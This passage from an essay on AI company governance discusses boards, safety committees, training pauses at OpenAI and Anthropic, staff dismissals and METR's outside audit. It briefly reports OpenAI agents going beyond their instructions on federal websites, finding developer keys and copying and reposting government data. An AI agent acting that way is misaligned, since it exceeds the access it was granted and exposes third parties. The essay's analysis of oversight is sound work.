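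Staff can defeat a board, as OpenAI's did in 2023 by threatening to leave together. They can also push a company towards caution. Siddiqui connects OpenAI's more cautious mood in September 2026 to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear their employees will decide they are "the bad guys" and go elsewhere. A board that wants to slow down may therefore find allies among its researchers, but it would be unwise to count on them, because staff who own shares also have money at stake.

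Safety staff are also the people directors most need to hear from. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, connects them with the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Wiblin, the researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different, weak reason in meetings held at the same hour. OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement, and said there had been a larger breach of trust, which it did not specify. Wiblin also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation.

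A company may dismiss people who leak its secrets, and the dismissals are weak evidence about Altman unless he made the decision or knew that the three had been talking to directors. But other researchers will probably become more careful about what they say and to whom. The safety committee could limit the damage by interviewing each of the three alone and telling the remaining staff that it had done so.

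### Who decided on the pauses?

OpenAI halted training twice in three months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face breach and lasted two weeks. In August the company reported early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development.

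The second halt came on Friday 25 September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that a few hours earlier OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys at the Department of Education, and in another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The following Monday it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

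Both reports came from the Associated Press, and they credit the company and its researchers without mentioning directors. That is only slight evidence that the safety committee was not involved in the pause, because a company would probably have its head of safety speak to reporters whether the committee had ordered the pause, approved it, or heard about it afterwards. Under OpenAI's written procedure, managers decide and the committee oversees, which suggests that the committee approved the pause. Christiano had joined sixteen days earlier, but nothing public connects the two events.

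Altman already wanted to slow down. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported on 11 September that he had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. The pause therefore cannot show whether the board could have imposed one against his wishes. The restart would be a better test if the committee had wanted to wait longer than Altman did, and its minutes would show whether it had. OpenAI could also state in its yearly public report how many times the committee required something that managers had not proposed. Zeros year after year would suggest that managers are very careful or that the committee is not doing much, and directors should want to know which.

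Anthropic's delay was milder. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic would also wait fourteen days before using any new frontier model in its own research to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

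Amodei announced the decision in an essay under his own name, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The essay is good evidence of what he wanted, but gives little evidence of whether the directors or trustees asked for the delay or he informed them of a schedule change that any chief executive can make. It counts in his favour that he publicly accepted the downside of a delay just after the company had acquired many new shareholders. But as at OpenAI, the chief executive favoured the cautious choice, so the decision did not test the board's power.

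In August, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much caution was necessary. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and said that no pause was necessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Directors who read the risk report had to decide whether to believe it.

### Can any board do this job?

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments have to step in. Their experience as OpenAI directors gives the argument some weight, because the company's structure was about as favourable to a board as a company's could be and they still failed to remove its chief executive for good.

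Taylor and Summers replied to the argument about profit pressure by defending Altman, which doesn't answer it. Even if Altman had been entirely candid in 2023, directors who wanted to halt a profitable product might have met the same resistance from staff and Microsoft. Taylor and Summers could cite better evidence now, because the safety committee has written powers that two attorneys general can enforce. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee has used those powers against managers' wishes.

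If Mowshowitz is right that the 2023 directors lost through poor execution, other developers' boards should prepare better, but good execution probably helps only if the people who could undo a board's decision will at least tolerate it. Market Basket's directors prepared, but they also had the support of the sisters who controlled the votes. Nvidia's directors had an interim chief executive ready but still reversed themselves. At an AI developer, the people who could undo the board's decision mostly gain from faster development, so a board that wants to stop development needs better preparation than one that wants to replace a failing manager.

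Toner told an interviewer the day after the US elections in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again, Infobae reported. Asked whether he could be trusted, she replied that if our hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy, we are in quite a bad way. She therefore wants different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. In September she had described the developers as locked in a race, each with a rival "breathing down their neck". On this view, a board's judgement of its chief executive matters less than it seemed to in 2023, because an honest chief executive faces the same competitors.

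Her argument is strong against relying on the chief executive alone, but weaker as a reason to give up on boards. A board already involves more people, and a regulator would also need someone inside the company who will tell it the truth. An untrustworthy chief executive would be the one most likely to mislead the regulator.

Governments may not soon take over the job of stopping dangerous models. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could have stopped a model's training only by proving to one court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin thinks this would mostly have left Anthropic to decide when to stop, though he concedes that the company had reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that had been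 hostile to it. After the criticism, Amodei said that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part that limited the states. If the law makes stopping a model that difficult, a developer's directors may be the only people able to do it in time.

### Checks by outsiders

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". METR did such a check on Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August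 risk report had understated this acceleration.

Boards rely on risk reports when deciding whether to let a training run continue, and an outsider, METR, found that this one understated an important figure. METR did not say that anyone had meant to mislead. The original measurement may have been poor, or the pace may have picked up after the report was finished, and directors may have had newer figures than the public did. Still, Anthropic's board could not have found the error by reading the report more carefully, and needed someone who had the data and no stake in the answer.

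Five days later Anthropic told investors, in an amended share-offering filing, that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's estimate was about what had already happened, so directors could usefully ask the company to explain the difference between the two.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see, and METR had to rely on Anthropic to show it the right data.

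The company's reason for the redactions doesn't apply to its own directors, who already have a duty to keep its secrets. The simplest improvement would be for METR to give the board and the trustees the full version in a meeting without managers, along with a list of anything Anthropic had declined to show it. Directors could then compare METR's account with that of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ask him about any factual disagreements.

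Independent auditing is voluntary so far. Toner said that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all agreed to let in independent auditors, but that without legal protection the auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". Her interviewer objected that an auditor paid by a company may go easy on it. She answered that the government should at least certify the auditors, as it does in aviation and car safety. A developer's board could help protect an auditor's independence without waiting for a law. It could have the safety committee hire the auditor, fix the fee and access for several years in advance, and require the board's consent before managers cancel the contract. At Meta or SpaceX, requiring the board's consent would offer little protection if the founder objected, so the auditor's independence would have to depend mostly on law.

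An outside assessor can report that a model is dangerous or that a risk report is wrong, but cannot stop the training run. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that decision still belongs to the board or the managers it oversees. Outside checks are therefore most valuable where directors have the power to act but lack reliable information.
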